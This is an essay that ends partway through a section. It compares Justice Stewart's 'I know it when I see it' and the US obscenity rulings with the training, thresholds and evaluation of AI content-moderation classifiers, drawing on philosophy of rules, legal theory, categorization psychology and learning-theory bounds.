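# Defining forbidden content by example: "I know it when I see it" and the training of AI content classifiers

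## Stewart's sentence and how a content classifier works

Justice Potter Stewart of the United States Supreme Court wrote "I know it when I see it" in a short opinion in 1964. The Court had to decide whether a French film was obscene, and therefore not protected as speech by the American constitution. Stewart named the kind of material he thought a state may punish and declined to define it, but still gave his verdict on the film. People have since used the phrase for many other categories that someone can apply but cannot define.

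Companies that run AI models have many categories like that. They want to keep their models from producing hateful, sexual or dangerous material, and they do much of this screening with classifiers. A classifier is a program that gives a piece of content a label, such as "violating" or "allowed". Its builders rarely have a strict definition, which states the conditions that all and only the members of a category meet. They usually have some paradigm cases, which are examples that competent judges agree are clearly inside or outside the category. They may also have a written policy of rules, exceptions and illustrations, which can fall well short of a definition. Courts have long faced the problem of how far examples can replace a definition, and classifier builders now face it in practice.

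### The film and the votes

Nico Jacobellis managed a cinema in Cleveland Heights, Ohio, where he showed Louis Malle's *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*). In the film, a woman bored with her marriage leaves her husband and family for a young archaeologist. Ohio's objections rested almost entirely on an explicit love scene in the last reel. Three judges, sitting without a jury, convicted Jacobellis on two counts of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film. They fined him $500 on one count and $2,000 on the other, and sentenced him to the workhouse if he did not pay. Two higher Ohio courts upheld the conviction. The film had played in about 100 of the larger American cities, including Columbus and Toledo, and at least two nationally known critics had ranked it among the best of its year.

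In *Jacobellis v. Ohio* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three, but no opinion had the support of more than two justices. William Brennan, joined by Arthur Goldberg, applied the Court's existing test for obscenity and found that the film did not meet it. Hugo Black, joined by William Douglas, thought that any conviction for showing a film violates the First Amendment, so the love scene did not matter to them. Byron White agreed with the result and gave no reasons. Stewart wrote only for himself. Among the dissenters, Chief Justice Earl Warren and Tom Clark would have let the Ohio finding stand because they thought there was enough evidence for it, and John Marshall Harlan would have given the states broad freedom to ban what they reasonably found offensive.

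Six justices therefore agreed on one film while holding at least three views of what the law may forbid. Someone who recorded only the outcome could not tell which category of forbidden material the film had been judged against.

Brennan applied the test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Roth v. United States* (1957), which asks whether an average person, judging by the community's present-day standards, would find that the main theme of the whole work "appeals to prurient interest". The Court explained that such material tends to excite lustful thoughts. It specified the average person and the whole work in response to the Hicklin test, an English rule of 1868 that let a court condemn a book for the effect of isolated passages on the most susceptible readers. In 1964 Brennan stressed that the work must also be utterly without social importance and go well past the customary limits of candour.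 He took the "community" to be the whole nation, which Warren disputed.

The *Roth* test has the form of a definition, but every term in it calls for a judgment. The justices recognized this. They accepted that there would be marginal cases and held that such cases do not make a law too vague to enforce. Nobody had asked them to rule on whether the particular books and circulars in the case were obscene, so they never applied the test and gave no examples of what it covered.

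### What Stewart wrote

Stewart's opinion is a single paragraph. He began by saying that one could read *Roth* in a variety of ways, and that the Court in that case had been "trying to define what may be indefinable". He then concluded that the Constitution limits criminal laws in this area to "hard-core pornography". After this, he declined to define further what fell under that "shorthand description", adding that "perhaps I could never succeed in intelligibly doing so". But he said that he knew it when he saw it, and that the film was "not that".

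The "it" in Stewart's sentence is hard-core pornography, and the word "obscenity" does not occur in the paragraph. Stewart first narrowed the category to its extreme end, where recognition is presumably easiest, and only then claimed to recognise its members. His claim is more modest than the one people usually quote him for, because it concerns clear cases and leaves open what he would have done with a film close to the line.

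He tried his powers of recognition on one item, and the answer was no. His two footnotes point to five earlier cases, and these lean the same way. Three of them are reversals a sentence long, with a citation to *Roth* or its companion case *Alberts* and no reasons:

- The U.S. Supreme Court's *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1957) freed a film, *The Game of Love*, in which, as Time summarised it, an older woman seduces a teenage boy.
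- The U.S. Supreme Court's *One, Incorporated, v. Olesen* (1958) concerned an issue of a magazine for homosexual readers. The Los Angeles postmaster had ordered its seizure, according to Middle Tennessee State University's *One Inc. v. Olesen (9th Cir.)*.
- The U.S. Supreme Court's *Sunshine Book Co. v. Summerfield* (1958) is a ruling that Harlan later cited for the point that not every portrayal of nudity is obscene.

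The fourth, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manual Enterprises v. Day* (1962), does contain reasons, in an opinion that Harlan wrote and Stewart joined. The case concerned three magazines of photographs of nude or nearly nude men. Harlan found them "dismally unpleasant, uncouth, and tawdry", but said this was not enough to make them obscene. The opinion also mentions photographs that police had seized from some of the magazines' advertisers and that "undoubtedly" counted as hard-core. These are the first positive examples, but Harlan did not describe them.

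Stewart took his fifth case, *People v. Richmond County News, Inc* (1961), from the New York Court of Appeals. In it, Judge Fuld had adopted the same term, "hard-core pornography", and described it as material that dwells on the "sexually morbid, grossly perverse and bizarre" with no artistic or scientific purpose. He held that *Gent*, a magazine of salacious cartoons, nude photographs and reprinted short stories, was not hard-core pornography. Fuld's description helps only a reader who already agrees with him about what is perverse. Warren made this objection in his *Jacobellis* dissent, asking who could define hard-core pornography any more clearly than obscenity.

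Suppose someone had to learn Stewart's category from this material alone. They would have six items with some identifiable content, counting *The Lovers*, and a verdict of "no" on all six. The rule "nothing is hard-core pornography" fits every one. Stewart clearly had more in mind than that, but he did not write it down, and another judge could learn it only by showing him more films. Harlan conceded that the outcome in these cases depends on how the material "happens to strike the minds of jurors or judges". Middle Tennessee State University's *Jacobellis v. Ohio (1964)* recounts that Stewart came to regret the phrase "I know it when I see it" and feared it would be his epitaph.

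### From content to a score to a decision

A content classifier also returns verdicts without reasons. It turns a message, an image or a whole conversation into numbers and computes a score, commonly between 0 and 1, for each category it covers. In a sample output from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, one item scores 0.95 for hate, 0.12 for violence, 0.08 for self-harm and 0.03 for sexual content. The program flags the item only for hate.

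A threshold turns the score into a decision, and any score above it counts as a flag. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *OpenAI moderation* describes software that rejects an item if its highest category score exceeds the developer's threshold or if OpenAI's own system has flagged it. A code sample in NVIDIA's *OpenAI Moderations API* uses a threshold of 0.5 for violence.

A developer cannot tell from a score of 0.5 alone how explicit an image is. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer asked whether 50% for sexual content meant "basically pornography or a woman in a short skirt". NVIDIA's page describes the category as content "meant to arouse sexual excitement" or that promotes sexual services, which does not answer the question either. This description is very close to the lustful thoughts of *Roth*, but refers to the content's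 purpose rather than its tendency. To find out what 0.5 means, the developer would have to look at many images that score about 0.5.

A classifier can check a user's request before or while an AI model works on it, and it can check the model's answer before the user sees it. A current OpenAI guide describes a service that returns scores for both along with the generated text. The model generates as usual, and the developer has to check the scores before passing the answer on.

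Checking a request is a different task from checking an answer, because the model may refuse a dangerous request. *UniGuard* (2026), a project on training such filters, applies this distinction in its instructions for making training data. A risky request is not enough for an "unsafe" label, and the conversation has to show whether the assistant complied, refused or gave away too much. The labels also include "borderline" and "unknown". A borderline case is one that competent, informed judges disagree about or cannot classify with confidence. A single threshold cannot represent such cases, because every score falls on one side or the other.

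Training determines how the classifier scores items. First, a person or another model labels many items. The classifier then scores an item, and a training program compares the score with the label and computes a penalty, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. If the label is "violating", a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of about 2.3. The program adjusts the classifier's internal numbers slightly to lower the penalty. It repeats these steps across the whole collection, often many times. Afterwards the classifier can score unlabelled items.

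No step in this procedure requires a definition. The classifier learns about the edge of the category from the labels and from the underlying model's earlier training on other text. If the labellers worked from a private sense of the category, as Stewart did, the classifier will approximate that sense, including its quirks. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), OpenAI's account of an early moderation system, acknowledges that subjective decisions are made throughout the process, from listing the categories to labelling the data, and that the finished tool can lose the nuance behind them.

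### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier's builders measure how well it works by comparing its flags with reference labels, which they treat as correct. In a hypothetical test of 1,000 model outputs, suppose 100 have the reference label "violating".

| | Reference label: violating | Reference label: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags it | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Classifier lets it pass | 40 | 880 | 920 |
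| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that truly violate, here 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers. A classifier with perfect precision and a recall of 0.10 has an F1 of only 0.18, although the ordinary average would be 0.55. Accuracy would be more misleading, because the classifier in the table classifies 940 of 1,000 items correctly, and a program that never flags anything would still classify 900 correctly.

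*TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety filters, uses the same formulas and describes the effect of each kind of mistake. A false positive (one of the 20) blocks safe content and makes the product worse to use, while a false negative (one of the 40) shows users unsafe content. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. With a lower threshold, the classifier might flag 160 items, 80 of them violating, which would raise recall to 0.80 and lower precision to 0.50.

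Published figures show the same tension. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) reports 95.2% precision, 80.0% recall and an F1 of 87.0% for Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifier. Nearly everything it flagged was unsafe according to the reference labels, but it missed a fifth of the unsafe content. Llama Guard 4 scored 90.1%, 77.5% and 83.3% on the same measures.

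Any errors in the reference labels affect all of these numbers. Suppose a second reviewer decides that 10 of the 20 false positives in the table are violations after all. Precision rises to 0.88, recall to 0.64 and F1 to 0.74, although the classifier has not changed. If there is a definition, the two reviewers can at least argue about which of them misapplied it, but without one it is not obvious what would make either of them right.

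### Where examples enter

The most familiar way to use examples is as labeled training data, and the choice of examples can matter a great deal. OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers* describes sentence templates with an empty slot for the subject. With a real group of people in the slot, the sentence is hateful, and with a random object such as "black blanket", it is harmless, so the two examples differ only in the words that decide the label. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples from this work raised an earlier model's area under the precision–recall curve for hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. This measure summarizes precision across all levels of recall and has a maximum of 1.

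Examples can also illustrate the rules in a written policy. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) presents two models that take a policy as part of their input and reason about how to label content under it. A developer can change the policy without retraining the model, and can add a few examples to each rule to show how to interpret it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach to developers who have too few labelled samples to train a good classifier for each risk and care more about explainable labels than speed.

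A developer can leave out the rules altogether, put a few labelled items into the prompt of a general-purpose language model, and ask it to label the next one. The model has to infer from the labelled items what they have in common. This is probably the closest current practice to asking someone to learn Stewart's category from the films he had ruled on.

A library of precedents, past cases stored with their verdicts, can hold far more examples than a prompt. For each new item, the system looks up the most similar cases and uses them to reach a verdict. *Case as Judge* (2026) first turns the content into a structured description of its meaning, then retrieves the precedents closest to that description. One of its test domains is content that sets men and women against each other, where the verdict is "violation" or "pass". *Case as Judge* argues that an ordinary classifier can distinguish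 only coarse regions of content, and that a cluster of close precedents narrows the uncertainty further.

Training labels, illustrated policies, prompts and precedent libraries all require someone to look at an item first and judge it. Stewart could do that, and he may well have been consistent about it. But a label also has to serve people who took no part in the judgment: the engineer who trains a classifier on it, the auditor who scores a filter against it, and the user whose text the filter blocks. Can someone who recognizes forbidden content without defining it produce labels that others can rely on?

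## What examples can and cannot fix about a category

Labels are useful to other people only if they determine something about items that nobody has labelled yet. A definition does this by stating conditions. "A vixen is a female fox" states two, and anyone who can recognise a fox and tell its sex can apply them to an animal the definition's author never saw. Someone who defines by example instead points to several items, gives a verdict on each, and adds, in effect, "and similar things", so the verdict on any other item depends on what counts as similar. Philosophers since Plato have mostly regarded this method as a stopgap for people who have not yet found the conditions.

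### Games and family resemblance

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains the best-known attack on that view. Wittgenstein asked readers to look for something common to everything we call a game. Many games have winners and losers, but a child throwing a ball against a wall doesn't win or lose, and patience has no competing players. He found no feature that all games share, only overlapping similarities like the build, eye colour and gait of people in one family, and he called these "family resemblances".

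Wittgenstein thought that joining the various features with "or" to make a common property was just playing with words. He also pointed out that we do not use "game" as a closed list. Anyone may draw a sharp boundary for a special purpose, just as one may define a pace as 75 cm, but people could measure in paces before that. The sharpened concept is related to the old one but not identical to it. He thought that looking for a definition in ethics or aesthetics is like tracing a sharp outline over a picture whose colours merge, where many different outlines would do equally well. If he was right, a company that writes an exact definition of "hateful" for its filter has made a new category, and must still check how closely that category matches the one it cared about.

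Wittgenstein denied that examples are inferior to definitions. Pointing and saying "Stand roughly there" usually works, and a listener can misunderstand a general definition too. But he also described a person who asks someone to show the children a game and is dismayed when they learn to gamble with dice. The speaker did not mean that sort of game, even if he had not thought of dice when he asked. Similarly, people who write content policies often learn what they meant by a category when they see a case they did not intend to include.

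### Going on in the same way

A harder problem is that examples can fit more than one rule, even when the category seems perfectly sharp. In *Philosophical Investigations*, a teacher trains a pupil to write series of numbers and tests him up to 1000. When the pupil is asked to continue the series "+2" past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil answers that he went on in the same way. He has understood the order to mean that he should go up in twos until he reaches 1000, then in fours until 2000, then in sixes, with the step growing again at each further thousand. Every number he wrote before 1000 fits both readings, so showing him the old examples again does not help.

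Putting the rule into words does not remove the difficulty, because the pupil still has to apply the words. A second rule for applying the first would raise the same difficulty. Any continuation seems to agree with any rule under some interpretation.

Wittgenstein took this paradox as a sign of a misunderstanding. He argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not another interpretation, and that people show it in how they act from case to case. They follow a signpost because they were trained to and because following signposts is a settled custom. A teacher who uses examples and practice need not know more than he passes on. Besides presenting examples, he watches the pupil's attempts and accepts or rejects them.

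Training a classifier means correcting it on examples, but its builders cannot assume that it will generalise from them as a person would, so they have to test it on other items. Wittgenstein held that nobody can obey a rule "privately", because thinking that one was obeying it would then be the same as obeying it. So a labeller whose own sense of the category is the only standard has no way to tell whether that sense has drifted.

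### Cases that nobody foresaw

Everybody except the pupil has an answer to the case he gets wrong, but the philosopher Friedrich Waismann was interested in cases for which nobody has one. He had seen drafts of Wittgenstein's book, according to *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, and in 1945 he published his own argument. If the cat next door grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, would it still be a cat? If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation, would it be gold? Our use of the words "cat" and "gold" has never had to cover such cases. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) define a term as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the established use of the term nor the other facts determine whether the term applies.

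Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. People's use of vague words such as "heap" and "pink" varies, and a more exact rule can fix that. In Shapiro and Roberts's example, we could agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. A more exact rule cannot remove open texture, because whoever writes the rule cannot close gaps they have not thought of.

Some gaps appear when an old assumption fails. The word "mother" worked well as long as the same woman produced the ovum and carried the child. A rule against sexual photographs of real people can have a similar gap. If its author assumed that somebody had stood in front of a camera, the rule does not settle what to do with a synthetic image that merely resembles someone. As Shapiro and Roberts note, speakers can respond by extending the word, using it in two senses or coining new terms. The earlier examples do not determine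 which of these they should choose.

Many philosophers would reject the gold example because they think "gold" refers to whatever has a certain underlying structure, so science will eventually settle the odd cases. This may well be right about gold, but there is no reason to expect anyone to discover an underlying structure for indecency. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* instead criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Perhaps there is a fact about whether the giant animal is a cat, and we cannot tell what it is. That would not help a labeller, because a correct label that nobody can discover cannot be used in training.

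In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) described a similar structure in law, using the example of a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car. Bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes share some features of the standard case and lack others. Hart called the standard cases the core of settled meaning and the debatable ones the penumbra, where "the classifier must make a decision which is not dictated to him". Hart's classifier was a person, who cannot deduce the answer from the rule but can still decide rationally. Hart granted that the criterion for such a decision seems to be some idea of what the law ought to be.

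The American jurist Lon Fuller thought that even the core was less secure than this. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) tested Hart's rule with the example of a truck in perfect working order that serves as a memorial in the park. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller thought nobody could know whether the rule covered it without asking what the rule was for. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone fixes the core. An item may therefore clearly fit the word used in a rule while it remains doubtful whether the rule covers it. For example, a clinical photograph of genitals may be as explicit as any image in a pornographic magazine, yet it may be unclear whether a rule against explicit images should apply to it.

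### Prototypes and stored examples

People often classify things without definitions, and psychologists have two main accounts of how. On one account, people compare a new item with the centre of a category. Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, used "prototypes" for the clearest cases, which she identified by asking people how good an example of the category each member was. People are quicker to confirm that a good example belongs to the category, and children learn the good examples first. Rosch and Mervis (1975) found that more typical members share more attributes with the rest of their category and fewer with rival categories. A simple model of this kind averages the known members of each category and assigns a new item to the category with the nearest average. Rosch was more cautious, and complained that people had begun to treat the prototype as a particular thing in the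 mind, when the evidence concerned judgments of typicality and did not show how people make them.

A rival account, *Context Theory of Classification Learning* (Medin and Schaffer, 1978), proposed that people store individual examples rather than an average, and judge a new item by the stored examples it resembles. The theory gives each feature a similarity between 0 and 1 and multiplies these numbers, so one large difference can outweigh many resemblances. For example, a mannequin looks like a human being in most respects, but nobody counts it as one. Multiplying also favours close matches. Suppose each mismatched feature contributes a factor s. Two stored examples, one with one mismatch and the other with three, give a total of s + s³, while two examples with two mismatches each give 2s². The first total is larger by s(1 − s)², which is positive whenever s is strictly between 0 and 1. In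 four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, the theory predicted people's classifications better than theories that add up the evidence from each feature.

Robert Nosofsky, in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, stated the general version. The probability that a person puts item i into category J is

P(J | i) = (sum of N_j × s_ij over the stored examples j in J) / (sum of N_k × s_ik over all stored examples k)

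Here N_j is the relative frequency of example j in the person's experience, and s_ij is the similarity of i and j. Similarity falls off exponentially with distance, s_ij = e^(−d_ij). If people can easily tell the features apart, the distance d_ij is the sum of the differences on each feature. Since e^(−(a + b)) = e^(−a) × e^(−b), adding these differences is the same as multiplying the similarities on each feature, as Medin and Schaffer had proposed.

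Nosofsky tested the formula on an older experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of individuals into two clubs. People classified the most typical description for each club with the greatest confidence, even though neither had appeared in training. The formula contains no prototype, yet with one adjustable number its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings. The typical descriptions are close to many stored members of their own club and far from those of the other, which can explain the confidence that had looked like proof of a prototype.

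The two accounts often lead to the same classification, but they treat exceptions differently. One unusual permitted image has almost no effect on an average of thousands of ordinary ones, while a store of individual examples keeps it available for comparison with similar images later. Developers face the same choice when they select examples for a prompt, since they can pick typical examples or ones similar to the content being classified.

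### Two rules for the same paradigm cases

Suppose a company scores each item on two features from 0 to 10: how explicit it is, and how serious its context is. It has four paradigm cases, written as (explicitness, context). It blocks a pornographic clip at (9, 1) and a crude sex story at (8, 2). It allows a joke about the weather at (1, 2) and a lecture on heart surgery at (2, 9). Two rules fit all four verdicts:

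- Rule A: block if explicitness exceeds 5.
- Rule B: block if explicitness exceeds 5 and context is below 5.

Rule A blocks a new medical image at (8, 8), and Rule B allows it. The company could collect a thousand more pornographic clips and weather jokes without learning which rule it wants.

The stored-example formula does return an answer, but this depends on how much each feature counts. Suppose we multiply the difference on each feature by a weight before adding. With the four cases stored once each, the results for the medical image are:

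| Weight on explicitness | Weight on context | Probability of "block" at (8, 8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | more than 0.99 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.01 |

All three settings assign a probability of at least 0.96 to the correct verdict on each of the four paradigm cases. The paradigms therefore do not settle the weights, which determine the verdict on the image. Comparing the image with the average blocked item and the average allowed item also depends on the weights. The image is nearer to the blocked average if the weights are equal, and nearer to the allowed average if context has three times the weight of explicitness.

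If the company allows the medical image, that verdict eliminates Rule A. There are 110 rules of the form "block if explicitness exceeds a and context is below b", where a is a whole number from 0 to 9 and b is a whole number from 1 to 11, with b = 11 meaning that context makes no difference. The four paradigm cases leave 61 of these rules, and allowing the medical image leaves 42. (Blocking it would have left 19.) The 42 rules still give different verdicts on other cases. At (8, 6), 14 block and 28 allow, and at (6, 4), 20 block and 22 allow.

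The new case determines the verdict on its own item and, if similarity counts for anything, on very similar items, but it does not show how far the exception extends. With equal weights and the medical image added to the store, the formula gives an item at (8, 5) a 0.53 probability of "block", which is nearly even odds. Nor can we tell from the case why the company allowed the image. The company may permit anything explicit in a serious context, or it may permit medicine but still block an equally explicit art film at (8, 8), and the two scores cannot express that difference.

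These counts are low only because all the candidates have one simple form. The grid of whole-number scores has 121 positions. If any assignment of "block" and "allow" to these positions could be the right one, labelling five of them leaves 2^116 assignments, and exactly half of these block any given unlabelled position, so the examples give no information about the rest of the grid. Learning from examples therefore requires some restriction on the candidates, and that restriction cannot itself come from the examples.

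### How many examples are enough

With a restriction in place, learning theory can say how many examples suffice. Let H be a finite set of candidate rules, and |H| the number of rules in it. Choose an error rate ε that is tolerable and a probability δ of being misled by an unlucky sample. The standard bound on the number m of labelled examples is

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

In the derivation, a rule is bad if it gives the wrong verdict on more than a share ε of the items the classifier will meet. The chance that a bad rule fits m independently drawn examples is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is at most |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives the bound. With that many examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate rule that fits them all has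 an error rate of at most ε.

For 2^20 (about a million) rules and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 20 × (13.86 + 3.00), or about 338 examples. For the 110 rules above, it gives 154. Doubling the number of candidate rules adds only about 14 examples, so a builder can use a large set of candidate rules.

The guarantee does not apply to 338 paradigm cases, because its proof assumes that the examples are a random sample of the content the classifier will later process. People pick paradigm cases because they are clear, so the sample is far from random. Suppose a tenth of real traffic is explicit material in a serious context. Rules A and B disagree about all of it, so at least one of them is wrong on 5% of traffic or more. Both rules fit every pornographic clip and every weather joke, so no number of those examples can distinguish between them. A random sample of 338 would almost certainly include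 some of the disputed material, since the chance of missing it all is 0.9^338, far below one in a trillion.

A random sample brings another difficulty, because someone has to label the disputed items. The bound holds only if each item has a correct label and some candidate rule fits them all. If labels conflict, a different bound applies, m ≥ (1/(2ε²))(ln|H| + ln(2/δ)), which ensures that every rule's error on the sample is within ε of its error on all traffic. For the same million rules, it gives about 3,511 examples. Error here still means disagreement with the labels, so if the labellers were guessing, the classifier learns to reproduce their guesses.

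The bound also applies only to the overall error rate. If 1% of traffic violates the policy, a program that never flags anything has an error rate of 1%, well below the 5% allowed. The guarantee holds only while the traffic resembles the sample, so it does not cover users who change their wording to get past the filter, or the new kinds of object that worried Waismann.

### Shared judgments of similarity

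One could object that nobody seriously considers 2^116 ways of filling in a grid, and this is largely true. People come to examples with a shared sense of what resembles what, which is why the pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 strikes us as odd. That shared sense narrows the candidates in a way that examples cannot, and without it teaching by example would hardly work.

The evidence that people agree is strong, but it mostly concerns clear cases. Rosch reports that people overwhelmingly agree on how good an example something is, even for categories whose boundaries they dispute. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged 540 pairs of an item and a category, in two sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed about intermediate items such as bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions. A shared sense of similarity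 evidently did not settle where "furniture" ends. These were everyday categories with no written policy, so a policy might do better.

Nosofsky and Johansen argue that similarity depends on context, because people attend to different features at different times. Shapiro and Roberts give the example of tomatoes, which a cook groups with lettuce and a biologist with oranges. The instruction "Block anything similar to these" is therefore incomplete until somebody decides which features matter, as a definition would have done.

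Pretraining makes it much easier for a model to learn from a few examples, because the model has already learned an enormous number of human distinctions. But overall resemblance can still mislead it. The hateful and harmless sentences that OpenAI made from a single template share nearly all their words. OpenAI's earlier classifier improved after training on such sentences, which suggests that the similarities it had already learned did not separate them well enough. A stronger model would probably need far fewer of these sentences.

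Making the model more capable would still not settle how to classify the medical image. A model that predicted human verdicts perfectly would predict that people disagree about bookends. Two operators can also want different things from the same model. Suppose one runs a drawing app for children and the other runs an image library for surgeons. Both could start from the same four paradigm cases and understand them correctly, yet the first could block the image at (8, 8) while the second allows it.

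## Recognising without defining: what the obscenity cases show

The drawing app and the surgeons' library could each hire one trusted person to rule on every new image. That person would not have to say which features matter. Examples alone do not settle new cases, but a judge who is still available can. Stewart was such a judge in 1964. He had offered few examples and no definition, but he stayed on the Court for another 17 years and could look at the next film. A defence of his sentence therefore has to be a defence of the person who does the recognising, and it goes roughly like this:

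1. People can recognise members of some categories that they cannot define.
2. People with the right training or experience do so consistently, so it does not matter much which of them decides.
3. Others can rely on consistent verdicts without knowing the conditions behind them.
4. A court may therefore punish people over hard-core pornography without defining it.

Experiments on categories such as furniture support the claim that people can recognise things they cannot define, at least when the examples are clear. The obscenity cases mainly test whether trained people judge consistently and whether anyone else can rely on their judgments.

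### The defence of trained judgment

Paul Gewirtz, a law professor at Yale, defended Stewart's sentence in a 1996 essay, *On "I Know It When I See It"*. He argued that nonrational elements such as emotion and intuition have a legitimate place in judging. This is quite plausible for obscenity, because the *Roth* test concerns the effect of material on an average person, and a viewer's own reaction is some evidence of that effect. Supreme Court justices tend to be unusual people, so their reactions are weaker evidence.

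In *Aesthetic Judging*, Oldfather (2018) says that court judges are better compared to judges in figure skating and gymnastics than to umpires. John Roberts had made the umpire comparison to the Senate in 2005, saying that judges apply the rules and do not make them. The rules of skating and gymnastics describe a good performance with words like "flow" and "artistry", because no wording could capture the necessary detail. A new judge in these sports learns the rest by watching hundreds or thousands of performances and seeing which ones experienced judges consider good. Oldfather finds the same view of law in Stewart's sentence and in Oliver Wendell Holmes's 1905 remark that "general propositions do not decide concrete cases".

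Oldfather admits that such judges can be suspected of deciding out of bias or politics. He therefore relies on institutions to keep bias in check, through long training in shared norms, rules on conflicts of interest and limits on outside information. His defence depends on these safeguards, and the Supreme Court fell short on training. Its justices had no shared training in judging pornography, and Douglas refused even to look at it. He wrote in *Paris Adult Theatre I v. Slaton* (1973), a case about two films at an Atlanta cinema, that he never read or saw the material in obscenity cases because he thought the First Amendment forbade him to act as a censor.

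Warren objected that "hard core" is no easier to define than "obscene". In one respect this does not count against Stewart, who did not claim he could define it. But the objection matters for everyone else who has to apply the category, such as a prosecutor in Ohio or a jury in Georgia.

Samuel Roth, the defendant in the 1957 case, received five years in prison and a $5,000 fine for mailing obscene material. According to the excerpts in Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *American Constitutionalism*, the majority required only "sufficiently definite warning" of what the law forbids, judged by common understanding and practices. This standard allows recognition without definition, provided ordinary people can foresee the verdict. Douglas thought they could not, and called any test based on what offends the community "too loose, too capricious". Harlan trusted judges more than juries to recognise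 obscenity, and thought many juries might condemn *Ulysses* or the *Decameron*. He wanted appeal judges to look at each work for themselves, and feared that the *Roth* test would encourage them to rely on "easy labeling" instead.

Stewart's sentence also assumes that looking at the film is enough. In two later decisions, the Court made the verdict depend on facts outside the material. Rosenblum (1976), in *The Judicial Politics of Obscenity*, explains that in *Ginzburg v. United States* (1966) the majority let titillating salesmanship count as evidence that material was obscene, even if the same material would be lawful in another context. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Court upheld a ban on selling minors certain pictures and publications, whether or not adults could buy them. Even a judge who could recognise obscene images perfectly would need to know how the material was advertised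 and who the customer was, and a classifier that receives only an image lacks that information.

### Six tests and no reasons

By 1967, the nine justices had six different views of what a government may suppress. William Brennan set them out in his own dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's Atlanta case:

| Justices | What a government may suppress as obscene |
|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Nothing |
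| Stewart | Hard-core pornography only |
| Harlan | Hard-core pornography if the federal government acts; if a state acts, anything its courts reasonably find to treat sex in a fundamentally offensive way |
| Brennan, Warren, Fortas | Material that appeals to prurient interest, is patently offensive and is utterly without redeeming social value |
| Clark | Material that appeals to prurient interest and is patently offensive, with social importance as evidence on those two points only |
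| White | Material whose main appeal is to prurient interest and that exceeds customary limits of candour |

In *Redrup v. New York* (1967), the Court stopped trying to reconcile these views. From then on it reversed a conviction whenever at least five justices, each using a personal test, thought the material was not obscene. Most of the reversals simply cited *Redrup*, without an opinion. Brennan counted at least 31 such cases by 1973, and Rosenblum cites other counts of 29 and 35.

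Black and Douglas always voted to reverse, so a publisher needed only three of the other seven votes. Brennan, Warren and Fortas would vote to reverse if a magazine had some trace of social value. If it had none but was fairly tame, Stewart and two others might. A lower court reading the one-line reversal could not tell which justices had supplied the votes, so it could not tell whether the next magazine needed to be tamer or to have more social value. Counting votes settled individual cases without producing a common standard.

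Rosenblum thinks more highly of the practice. The original *Redrup* opinion, which seven justices joined, did give some reasons. None of the cases involved a law specifically about juveniles, a display that unwilling people could not avoid, or the kind of salesmanship the Court had condemned in *Ginzburg*. Rosenblum took this as a new test of the seller's conduct, and considered 1967 to 1971 the only period in which the Court's obscenity policy was tenable. Brennan, who was on the Court, described the justices applying separate tests and counting the votes. His account probably deserves more weight, but the reversals are consistent with both, because verdicts without reasons don't show which test produced them.

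The trial judge in Atlanta, working with this body of law, watched both films and wrote that they could fairly be considered obscene, assuming it was enough for the actors to have "cavorted about in the nude indiscriminately". But he concluded that the films "are not obscene". Brennan could not tell whether the judge meant that the Constitution protected the films, or only that the state could not stop willing adults from watching them. The Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously found the same films obscene. Brennan blamed his own Court, writing that its failure to set predictable standards had left "no probability of regularity" in lower courts' decisions (quoted in Hagle, 1991, *But Do They Have to See It to Know It?*).

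### What the votes reveal

The justices may still have been more consistent than their opinions suggest. *Cumulative Scaling as a Method for Analyzing Judicial Behavior* (Weaver, 1969) tabulates their votes in twelve obscenity cases from 1957 to 1966. Stewart took part in nine of these and sided with the publisher, seller or exhibitor every time. Black and Douglas, who opposed every obscenity conviction, voted the same way in all nine, so the votes alone do not show whether Stewart was recognising a category or rejecting one. Some of the votes also decided questions other than whether the material was obscene. In *Smith v. California* (1959), for example, the Court struck down a law because it let the state punish booksellers who did not know that a book was obscene.

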